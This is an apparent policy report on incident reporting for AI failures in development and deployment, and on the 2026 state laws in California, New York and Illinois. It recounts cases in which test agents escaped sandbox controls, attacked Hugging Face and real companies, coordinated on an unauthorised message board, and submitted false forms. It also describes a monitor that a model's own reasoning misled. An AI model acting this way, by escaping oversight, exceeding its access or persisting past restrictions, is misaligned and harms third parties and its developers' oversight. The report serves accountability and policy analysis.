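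This works less well for a general-purpose chatbot. The same model might give a patient bad medical advice and write faulty accounting software. Two agencies could each receive one complaint without learning that both involved the same model. Gailmard and colleagues therefore want agencies to be able to cross-reference their reports, possibly through a central AI office.

### The Stanford proposal

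Gailmard and colleagues at Stanford University go further and propose adverse event reporting for AI. In such a system, a government body, alone or with partners, collects reports of harmful events and near misses in a standard form. The law must specify which events count, what a report contains, who files it and when, who may read it, and what penalties or protections apply. The proposal draws on 21 studies of American reporting systems and a comparison of 11 existing systems.

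*Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief, argues for reporting after release because earlier testing cannot reveal every failure. Developers can test a model on medical questions, but they cannot reproduce every clinic in which someone will use it. The brief calls this a known unknown, because the developer knows which question remains open. An unknown unknown is a capability or use that nobody thought to test. Other businesses may also retrain the model and unintentionally weaken its safeguards. Some failures are so rare, or develop so gradually, that they appear only after many people have used the product for a long time. The brief compares the present situation to the early years of social media, when companies had no duty to monitor or report harms and policymakers learned about them from crises.

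Gailmard and colleagues propose requiring developers to report a narrow set of severe events, while users and other businesses could report less serious ones voluntarily. They would start with a narrow set because too many trivial reports would hide the important ones, and they would review the criteria regularly. They would also protect a company that reports promptly and openly from punitive enforcement, unless it had been wilfully negligent. This might persuade companies to report more, but it could also leave a regulator with less power over a company that reports well but has poor safety.

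Reports are hard to interpret without knowing how often people use a system. A hundred complaints would be alarming for a product with a thousand users, but would mean much less for ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time of the sycophancy update. Anthropic could calculate its 0.8% because it knew the total number of requests, and a regulator would need the same information from every developer.

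### The CSET proposal

Dixon and Frase agree that the United States needs both mandatory and voluntary reports, and add citizen reports from the public, journalists and watchdog groups. They argue that none of these is enough alone. Voluntary reporting in healthcare, for example, missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. CSET proposes a single set of minimum requirements that each agency could adapt to its own field, and an independent agency to investigate the root causes of significant incidents.

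*AI Incident Collection*, an earlier explainer by Frase and Dixon, describes the spread of AI as an experiment that researchers should observe while it happens, because systems may behave differently in untested conditions. CSET hopes to learn about trends in harm from the combined reports, and about their causes from the investigators. The Stanford group also wants to know whether existing laws are sufficient, and acknowledges that the data might show that some feared harms are less common than expected.

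The cases of 2025 suggest that such a system would help most with harms that companies are otherwise unlikely to hear about. OpenAI learned without a regulator that users disliked the new GPT-4o, and it withdrew the update within days. It would have been less likely to hear from the family of someone who had followed the model's bad advice and stopped using ChatGPT. A report from that family could have revealed a harm that the company's ratings and tests did not measure. But an investigator would also have needed OpenAI's training records to trace the harm to the new reward signal, and a system that collects only reports from after release would not contain them.

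## How were the failures of 2026 in training, testing and internal use reported?

Customer complaints helped expose the faults in GPT-4o and Claude Code. A model under test has no customers, so its developer often has to find failures by searching old records, sometimes many months later. In the best-known case of 2026, however, the victim noticed the failure before the developer did.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

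In July 2026 OpenAI was internally testing the hacking skills of several models, with some of their safeguards reduced. The models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. Like the invented case of the stray test, the incident was a development failure with an outside victim.

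The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, but OpenAI did not conclude until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to cancel a set of credentials and learned that they were already invalid because of the attack. OpenAI (2026) published its first notice on July 21, eight days after the attack ended.

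Hugging Face had begun its investigation without knowing whose agents had attacked it. Its security team tried to analyse the attack with leading AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the material. The news site The Record reported that the team had to use a freely downloadable model on its own machines. By July 29 Hugging Face had published a technical postmortem. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write it, told Fortune (2026) that his main conclusion was that the agent had been exploring what it could do, not trying to cause damage.

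OpenAI released its own account in instalments. On July 29 it said that the security company CrowdStrike was helping it check what the models had done in its network and elsewhere, and that two independent AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, were assessing the models' behaviour. That week it acknowledged that the intrusions had reached several more outside services. At a security conference on August 5, OpenAI revealed that the agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Its 37-page technical report followed on August 26, 36 days after the first notice. METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis the same day (Fortune, 2026).

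The August documents substantially changed the public account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* adds that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the attack. OpenAI now described the incident as a failure of alignment (whether a model acts as its developer intends) as much as a failure of security.

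The explanation of the agents' behavior also changed. In July, the press reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for the answers to their test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

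The warning signs show that a near miss can stay private. OpenAI's staff could have reported the earlier escapes in May or June, but the public heard about them only after a later escape had damaged another company, Hugging Face. If the agents had failed to get in, OpenAI would have had much less reason to publish anything.

### Anthropic's first three cases

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's notice, Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests and stopped running them the same day. By July 24 it had found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. On July 27 it notified the three affected organisations and Irregular, the contractor whose test environments were involved. Anthropic published its account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on July 30.

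In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, an exercise known as capture the flag. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access. In fact it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and the instructions set no limits on where it could look. Each incident involved a different model:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. This happened in four separate runs. The model obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data.
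- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public repository. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. Through one of them, the model got into the infrastructure of a security company that had nothing to do with the test.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

All three were development failures, because Anthropic runs these tests before it releases a model. The earliest happened in April, so it had gone undetected for 12 to 16 weeks. By July 30 Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

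Anthropic contrasted its "proactive review" with OpenAI's case, in which the victim had already discovered the attack. A letter published by the office of US Representative Casar pointed out that the review began only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. The letter said that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. It also criticized the company for not providing information that members of Congress had requested.

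Anthropic says it started the review in response to OpenAI's disclosure, so calling the review "proactive" is generous. But nobody outside the company had complained, and the affected organisations might not have learned what had happened without the review. OpenAI's publication led a competitor to check for the same problem within two days, which a confidential report to a regulator might not have done.

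### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic found the incidents by searching transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did during each run. It first searched transcripts of the cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The company relied on an AI agent for this search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly.

The agent missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed this in August while gathering records to share with METR. When they scanned these transcripts, they found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic disclosed the incident on September 9. METR's planned investigation thus improved the company's account before METR had published any findings.

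Anthropic then searched much more widely. The new collection contained roughly 481 million transcripts, including everything from its Frontier Red Team (the group that tests models for dangerous abilities), many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and the tasks used for reinforcement learning. The search had two stages:

1. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9% of the total.
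2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts for harmful conduct.

The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test of how many unknown ones the method would miss. Using Claude as the reviewer also carries a risk. Anthropic separately tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that it was in a simulation.

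The first stage of the search scans transcripts for web addresses, so it could miss failures that did not involve going online, such as an agent deleting its developer's research records. The results are mainly evidence about unauthorised activity on the internet, and much weaker evidence about damage inside the company.

Anthropic later widened the search again to include tests in which it had deliberately given Claude internet access. It first looked for incidents as severe as those of the summer and found none. It then looked for milder cases, in which a model had used real websites in ways the company did not intend, and reported them in a third disclosure on October 9. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's description of the search.

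### From operational error to model behaviour

In July Anthropic had called its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and its test. According to this explanation, Claude attacked real systems because its instructions said it had no internet access, so it assumed that whatever it found was part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped when it recognised a real target.

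Anthropic began to change its security before it revised this explanation. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which it published on August 31, described practices that outside evaluators would have to follow when they ran models with reduced safeguards. It also explained that cybersecurity tests are unusually risky because they reward a model for persisting and working around obstacles, and because a developer runs them many thousands of times, so even rare behaviour is likely to appear eventually.

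By September 9 Anthropic had concluded that the models' behaviour was a larger part of the problem. It identified tendencies toward biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in a way that justifies continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

Much of the evidence came from resampling, in which researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript, changed the information it was given, and checked whether it acted differently. Making it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real had little effect on its actions, although it became more likely to acknowledge possible harm. It stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous. This is hard to reconcile with the July explanation, which implied that better information would have changed the outcome.

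In a second experiment, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs from the incident without the preceding conversation. These copies were much more likely to judge that the outputs came from real systems than the model had been during the incident. Because the information was the same, the difference suggests that the preceding context influenced the model's judgment. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity, but said this gave only weak evidence of a mismatch between its statements and its internal state.

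Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it continued much less often. The internal research model had stopped in the original run but carried on in most of the reruns, so its good behaviour may have been luck. This undermines the most hopeful comparison in the July post.

Anthropic also tested newer models in simulated versions of the incidents. In one simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The company was unsure how well the results would carry over to real systems. It could not find a single root cause in training.

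Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed on the basis of what Claude wrote, and blamed its wish to disclose quickly. The September assessment also stated that Opus 4.7 had deleted records belonging to the real company, whereas the July description mentioned only access to data and the extraction of information.

The operational explanation was incomplete but partly right. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the people who set up the tests had isolated the environments as intended. But it changed its view of what the models did once the isolation had failed, and fixing only the network connection would not have corrected the models' behavior.

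The revision came 41 days after the first public account. Publishing early was still the better choice, because waiting for the fuller analysis would have kept the public uninformed until then. Anthropic's mistake was to give a firm diagnosis along with the early facts. It could have published the dates of discovery and notification, which did not depend on why Claude had acted as it did, and left the cause open.

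### A false tip and 20 visa applications

The October disclosure included a case from July 18, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages as part of an automated test. One of the pages belonged to a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model submitted a form claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched a description. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the model left the name and contact fields empty.

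The website treated the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that police found it in the site's records only after Anthropic told them about it. The police found no sign that anyone had gained unauthorised access to their systems.

Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, 72 days after the event, and notified the police nine days later, on October 7. Its representatives met police officials the next day. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reported that the department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable. The department also said that Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards so that its tests could not affect city systems without the city's knowledge.

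The criticism covers both parts of the delay, but they need different remedies. Better monitoring could have shortened the 72 days. The nine days depended on how quickly Anthropic's staff checked the case and contacted the police. They might have needed some of that time to find out what else the model had submitted, but in July the company had notified victims of much more complicated intrusions within three days of finding them. The low severity of the tip is a partial excuse, but not a very good one, because the website's spam filter had prevented the harm rather than Anthropic's own controls.

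Anthropic also explained the Philadelphia case differently from the other October cases. It described most of those as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. In Philadelphia, Claude had less of a restriction to work around. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic said that the model seemed to have been producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. More complete instructions might have prevented the tip, although a careful human tester would probably have known not to send one.

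Another case is better described as persistence. A model was supposed to complete a practice version of a government form but could not use it, so it found the real website and submitted the form there. Anthropic did not identify the agency.

The US State Department separately confirmed that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that Anthropic informed the department on Thursday, October 8, and that officials said they had processed none of the applications. PJ Media dates 19 of the applications to August 2025 and one to May 2026. Curi and colleagues give the same months without a year. If PJ Media is right, the first 19 went undiscovered for about 13 months.

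Anthropic sorted the October cases into four types of unintended behaviour and said that those it had identified had "minimal real-world impact". It did not name the outside organisations because some had asked it not to. It told each affected agency and briefed the White House, which responded the same day by demanding immediate disclosure from all AI companies. The Philadelphia police had already issued their own statement that morning, before Anthropic went public. Hugging Face had also gone public before the developer in its case, but the police were able to do so only because Anthropic had told them what had happened.

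According to Anderson, OpenAI had published a comparable group of six reports in September on what it called "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. Publishing milder cases together lets outsiders look for patterns they could not see in a single event. But the developer chooses which cases to include, so outsiders can learn little from six or four of them about how often such behaviour occurs.

### Failures with no known victim

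Some development failures cause no damage outside the company, and the public may learn of them only from a document written for another purpose. The training error that Anthropic disclosed alongside Claude Mythos Preview is an example.

A much longer lapse occurred on the platforms where contractors converse with Anthropic's models and rate their answers. Anthropic introduced filters in May 2025 to stop its models from helping with biological weapons, but the filters did not run on these platforms until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges with the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which describes a risk report by Anthropic.

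A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the system that recorded suspicious conversations, so staff had no list of possible misuse and would have had to search the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic conceded that many vendors could not have screened out even relatively unsophisticated attackers. The lack of a known victim is weak evidence that nobody misused the models, because the failure also removed the easiest way to detect misuse.

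The lapse counts as a development failure because the contractors were helping to train and assess the models, although the system would have looked to them much like an ordinary chatbot. Anthropic reported the problem in a general risk document, where readers have to find it among many other topics.

System cards have a related weakness, because they appear only when a model is released. Mythos Preview's system card could include failures from the six weeks of internal use before the model's announcement, if Anthropic chose to disclose them. But a model used only internally has no release date, so it might never get a system card. Such models were involved in both the Hugging Face attack and one of Anthropic's July cases.

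Anthropic said in September that it would set up a regular process for publishing findings about model behaviour outside its system cards, with criteria for what it reports and when. This could close part of the reporting gap. Outsiders can judge the process only if Anthropic publishes the criteria and applies them even to embarrassing cases.

### Where the time went

| Case | Stage | Event | Developer detected it | Affected party told | Made public | Form |
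|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Internal testing | July 11–13, 2026 | July 20 | Hugging Face already knew | July 16 by the victim, July 21 by OpenAI | Notices, then postmortems and an outside analysis |
| Anthropic's first three intrusions | Testing before release | From April 2026 | July 24 | July 27 | July 30 | Postmortem |
| Anthropic's fourth intrusion | Testing before release | January 2026 | August | By September 9 | September 9 | Assessment of model behaviour |
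| False police tip | Automated testing | July 18, 2026 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 | Police statement, then a company report |
| Visa applications | Testing | August 2025 and May 2026, according to PJ Media | Late September 2026 | October 8 | October 9 | State Department's confirmation to the press |
| Missing biological-weapons filters | Human feedback for training | May 2025 to April 2026 | Not stated in press coverage | No known victim | 2026 | Periodic risk report |

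In Anthropic's cases, most of the delay came before the company knew that anything had happened. The fourth intrusion went undetected for at least six months. The police tip went undetected for 72 days, and the victim received a warning nine days after that. A deadline that starts at discovery would have applied only to those nine days. It would not make a company search sooner, and it would never take effect for a company that never searched.

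OpenAI identified its role nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began. That was much faster than Anthropic, but it does not show that OpenAI had better monitoring. Hundreds of agents had attacked a technology company whose own security team noticed. The behaviour behind the attack had been present in OpenAI's research environment since May, and measured from then, OpenAI also took more than two months to respond properly.

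### What outside investigators could examine

Much of the evidence in these cases comes from the companies whose models caused the harm. Independent investigators can check a company's account, but only using the access the company gives them.

Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days to form an independent view of how the agents had behaved. Fortune reported that OpenAI limited the investigation to events between July 7 and July 13. The investigators stated that, except where they said otherwise, OpenAI had not removed information important to their conclusions.

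This was enough time to produce a detailed account of how the agents coordinated and to correct the early explanation of their purpose. But the period excluded May and June, when the behaviour emerged and OpenAI missed its warning signs, so readers depend on the company's own technical report for those months. An investigation of model behaviour over seven days also could not establish whether managers had responded reasonably to what staff knew beforehand, which may be the more important question for preventing another attack.

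OpenAI's choice of dates is defensible because a narrow investigation could finish quickly, and the public received the findings just six weeks after the attack. A longer investigation might have delayed useful findings. OpenAI could have covered the earlier months without that delay by publishing the first analysis in August and letting the investigators continue.

Anthropic agreed to broader terms with METR. The investigators could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, whom Anthropic would allow to share confidential information. In July the company had also said METR would be able to run the relevant models. The initial agreement covered all four intrusions and lasted eight weeks, with an option to extend it. In its letter, Casar's office asked about access to METR's full findings and requested a date.

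Anthropic also chose to publish the Mythos 5 transcript so that other researchers could check its analysis. It had said in July that it could not yet release more transcripts because it needed to protect the affected organisations. That is a good reason to withhold names and technical details, but the public can therefore independently examine only the incident that Anthropic considered most concerning.

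The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported another incident during its own tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic left it out of the September assessment but said it planned to analyse those transcripts as well. As an outside evaluator that had seen the failure itself, AISI could report it without first asking the developer for access.

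## What must be reported under the laws of California, New York and Illinois?

In most of these cases, the developer decided whether and when to tell the public. Three US states have passed laws that take part of that decision away, but only California's was in force in the summer of 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and a summary of the Illinois act by the technology vendor Carahsoft. All three define a reportable incident in almost the same words, so California's handling of the Hugging Face breach is a good guide to which incidents the other two laws will not cover.

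### Who must report in California

SB 53 applies to frontier developers. A company becomes one as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 computing operations, so the law can apply before a model is finished. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also count toward this threshold. The duty to report incidents is slightly narrower because it concerns frontier models, and a model that has used only a tenth of its planned computing power is arguably not yet a frontier model.

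Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents. Developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk and send the state regular summaries about internal use. Legislators had narrowed the bill to meet objections. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, among other changes.

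### What counts as a critical safety incident

The California Legislature listed four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Kind of incident | What has to happen | Must anyone be hurt? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or altered weights | Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation | Yes, at least one death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
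| Loss of control | The model escapes control | Yes, at least one death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | The model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No |

These thresholds are high. An agent that stole $900 million without hurting anyone would not cause a reportable incident unless it had also deceived its developer. Damage to intangible property such as data counts, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not. The law's chapter on whistleblowers uses a slightly broader definition of an incident, which also covers the theft of model weights that leads only to property damage.

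The definition covers models in training, in internal use and on sale, but in practice it leaves out most development failures and most deployment failures. Suppose a chatbot gives bad medical advice and one patient dies. Nobody has stolen the weights, the harm is far below the catastrophic threshold, and the model has not deceived its developer. The law doesn't define "loss of control", but the phrase doesn't naturally describe a wrong answer to a question. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o would not have qualified either.

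### Deadlines, secrecy and penalties

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Neither rule requires the developer to warn the company or person whose systems its model has damaged.

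The report can be very short. Cal OES must provide a way to submit the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. Only the last item separates failures in development from failures in deployment, and it would let Cal OES count them separately without running two systems.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law because the Legislature found that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Cal OES and the Attorney General may share the reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. There are so few frontier developers that it may be difficult to say anything useful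 about an incident without revealing which developer was involved.

If a developer above the $500 million revenue threshold fails to report an incident, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but do not face this penalty.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

SB 53 also requires developers above the revenue threshold to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates in writing, whether or not an incident has occurred. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page repeats this requirement.

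An earlier draft would have made this information public. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, said the bill would force companies to conduct and publish risk assessments for models they used internally, which no major developer was then doing. The final law keeps the summaries confidential, and Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

The state can learn from the summaries about a danger before it causes harm, and about a model the developer never intends to release. Each large developer must also explain in its published framework how it manages the risk that a model in internal use will get around oversight. A developer could therefore include a warning in a summary after a series of minor escapes, even if none was reportable alone. OpenAI's agents had been showing the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack since May 2026. If OpenAI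 had assessed what that behaviour meant for catastrophic risk, Cal OES might have received a summary before or soon after the attack in July.

But a developer could comply without mentioning a single event. The law requires a summary of the developer's risk assessments, not a list of incidents and near misses or the evidence behind the conclusions. It also doesn't cover risks below the catastrophic level. The invented model that deleted two months of its developer's research records would probably not appear in a summary unless the developer saw the deletion as a sign of a catastrophic risk.

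The law does not define "internal use", which may be its largest gap. Staff who use an unreleased model to write the company's software are clearly using it internally, but it is less clear whether an automated test or a training run counts. Elsewhere the law lists "development, storage, use, or deployment" as separate activities, so a developer could argue that testing is part of development and that the summaries need not cover it. Most of the known failures of 2026 happened during testing. Cal OES could reduce the uncertainty by publishing guidance on whether it expects the summaries to include tests.

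Cal OES must also trust the developer's account to some extent. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would usually include an optimistic summary.

### Did the Hugging Face breach qualify?

Nobody is known to have died or been injured because of the breach. This rules out two of the four kinds of incident, stolen weights and loss of control, because both require death or injury, even though OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents.

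The agents' actions are closer in kind to catastrophic harm. The definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, and the agents did both. But there would also have had to be more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties, and the published accounts describe nothing on that scale.

That leaves deception of the developer, which requires no injury. The agents got past OpenAI's controls and coordinated on an unauthorised message board, but getting past a control does not always involve deceiving anyone. They also used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face. That is easier to call deceptive, but it was directed at Hugging Face, and the law covers only deception of the developer. A report would have been due only if the agents had also misled OpenAI, for example by disguising what they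 were doing, and if this had shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deciding that would take a close reading of the agents' logs, which OpenAI holds.

California decided that the breach did not have to be reported because it fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a similar account in Politico, and adds that comparable failures that Anthropic and Meta disclosed soon afterwards did not have to be reported under the law either.

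KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons why the law did not cover the incident. The first is that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. This explains most of the result, but it overlooks that the law also covers deception, even when no one is harmed. The second is that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute's exclusion is narrower than that and applies only to deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and KQED itself reports that nobody had told the models to leave the test environment or break into another company's servers.

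The state's conclusion still seems right, because there is little public evidence that the agents deceived OpenAI. But the reason matters for later cases, because if regulators adopted KQED's broader reading, a model that deceived its developer during any safety test would be exempt. Developers find many of their most worrying results in these tests.

A duty to report within 15 days would not have made OpenAI publish its first notice any sooner. The company concluded on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, which would have set the deadline at August 4, and it published the notice on July 21. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. The law would matter more for a developer that preferred to say nothing. KQED points out that other developers' silence does not prove that their models have never escaped. It contrasts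 these developers with hacked companies, which California does require to disclose data breaches.

### The author's reply

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Mission Local reports that eight members of Congress from California had opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Newsom that called the concerns behind it "hypothetical".

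Wiener told KQED after the breach that he still considered SB 53 strong. He said he had worked hard with the governor on a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign, and that the work was unfinished because AI was changing so quickly. This is a fair account of the political compromise, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the law missed the clearest case so far of a model attacking another company.

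On September 4 Wiener joined legislators from New York and Illinois in asking the leading AI companies to form a voluntary, industry-wide safety pact, although all three states had already passed frontier AI laws. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them calling the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all". OpenAI has meanwhile asked California to toughen its law, which The Next Web notes the company had once fought.

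### When a model deceives its developer

Deception by a model is the only kind of critical safety incident that can be reportable before anyone is harmed, so it is the most relevant to development failures. The exception for evaluations is sensible because developers try to elicit deception from models, sometimes in thousands of test runs, and a duty to report every instance would discourage careful testing. Training and ordinary internal use are not evaluations, so deception in those settings remains reportable if it is serious enough.

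The exception's scope is unclear. KQED describes a test in which a researcher challenged an early version of Claude Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so, then found a way to reach the wider internet, which the researcher had not asked it to do. If it had deceived Anthropic while carrying out the requested task, the exception would probably apply. Whether the exception would cover deception during the additional steps is less clear. Those steps took place in the "context" of the evaluation, which favours an exemption, but the researcher had not designed the test to produce them.

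The exception also covers findings that a regulator would surely want to know about. If a deliberate test revealed that a new model can fool every monitor its developer has, the developer would not have to file an incident report. The information might reach the state in a summary about internal use, or the public in the risk assessment that large developers must publish with each new model. Either document can arrive months later, and the developer decides how prominently to mention the finding.

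Outside evaluations, the hardest condition to apply is materially increased catastrophic risk. For example, an unreleased model that staff have asked to maintain some software might delete a file by mistake and edit the log to hide the deletion. The model would have deceived its developer and subverted its monitoring outside any test. One developer might reasonably conclude that a missing file has no connection to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and not report it. Another might report it to Cal OES, reasoning that a model that falsifies logs to hide a small mistake could also do so to hide a dangerous one.

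### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's law is the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment followed in March 2026, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the third law, Illinois's, on July 6, 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Except for the penalties, the table's Illinois details come from the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as the state Senate passed it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted law closely follows the other two states' definitions and thresholds.

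| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | The same four |
| Clock | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning enough for a reasonable belief | 72 hours from learning enough for a reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same |
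| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Internal use | Confidential summary every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Same, but the office must agree to a different schedule | Same, but the agency must agree to a different schedule |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
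| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) contrasts California's 15 days with New York's 72 hours, but when the reporting period starts also matters. A California developer could argue that it has not "discovered" a critical safety incident until it has confirmed that the event meets the definition. In Illinois, the period starts when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If the Hugging Face breach had qualified, OpenAI's conclusion on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible would have started the period, and a report would have been due by July 23.

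New York's law gives both starting points, joined by "or", without specifying which one governs if they fall on different days. A developer might claim that it can wait for its own formal determination. Regulators should reject that reading because it would make the reference to reasonable belief pointless, but the office could settle the question in its rules.

New York's original reporting trigger was much better suited to development failures. Best Law Firms' *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies* explains that under the first version a "safety incident" could include a frontier model acting on its own in a way that no user had asked for, provided that demonstrable evidence also pointed to an increased risk of critical harm. Nobody had requested what the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, so the argument would have been about the evidence of risk. The March amendment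 replaced this trigger with California's definition four months before the breach.

New York gives its regulator some practical advantages. Large developers must file a disclosure statement that names three people for the office to contact, renew it every two years, and help pay the office's running costs. The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. This limit is unlikely to exclude any widely used product, but it might exclude a model that a company uses only internally in another state.

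The states also differ on what happens if the federal government creates a similar duty. California may let developers comply by following an equivalent federal rule, even one that doesn't require reports to the state, so it could eventually stop receiving incident reports. New York has the same option but requires developers to send the state's own office a copy at the same time as the federal report.

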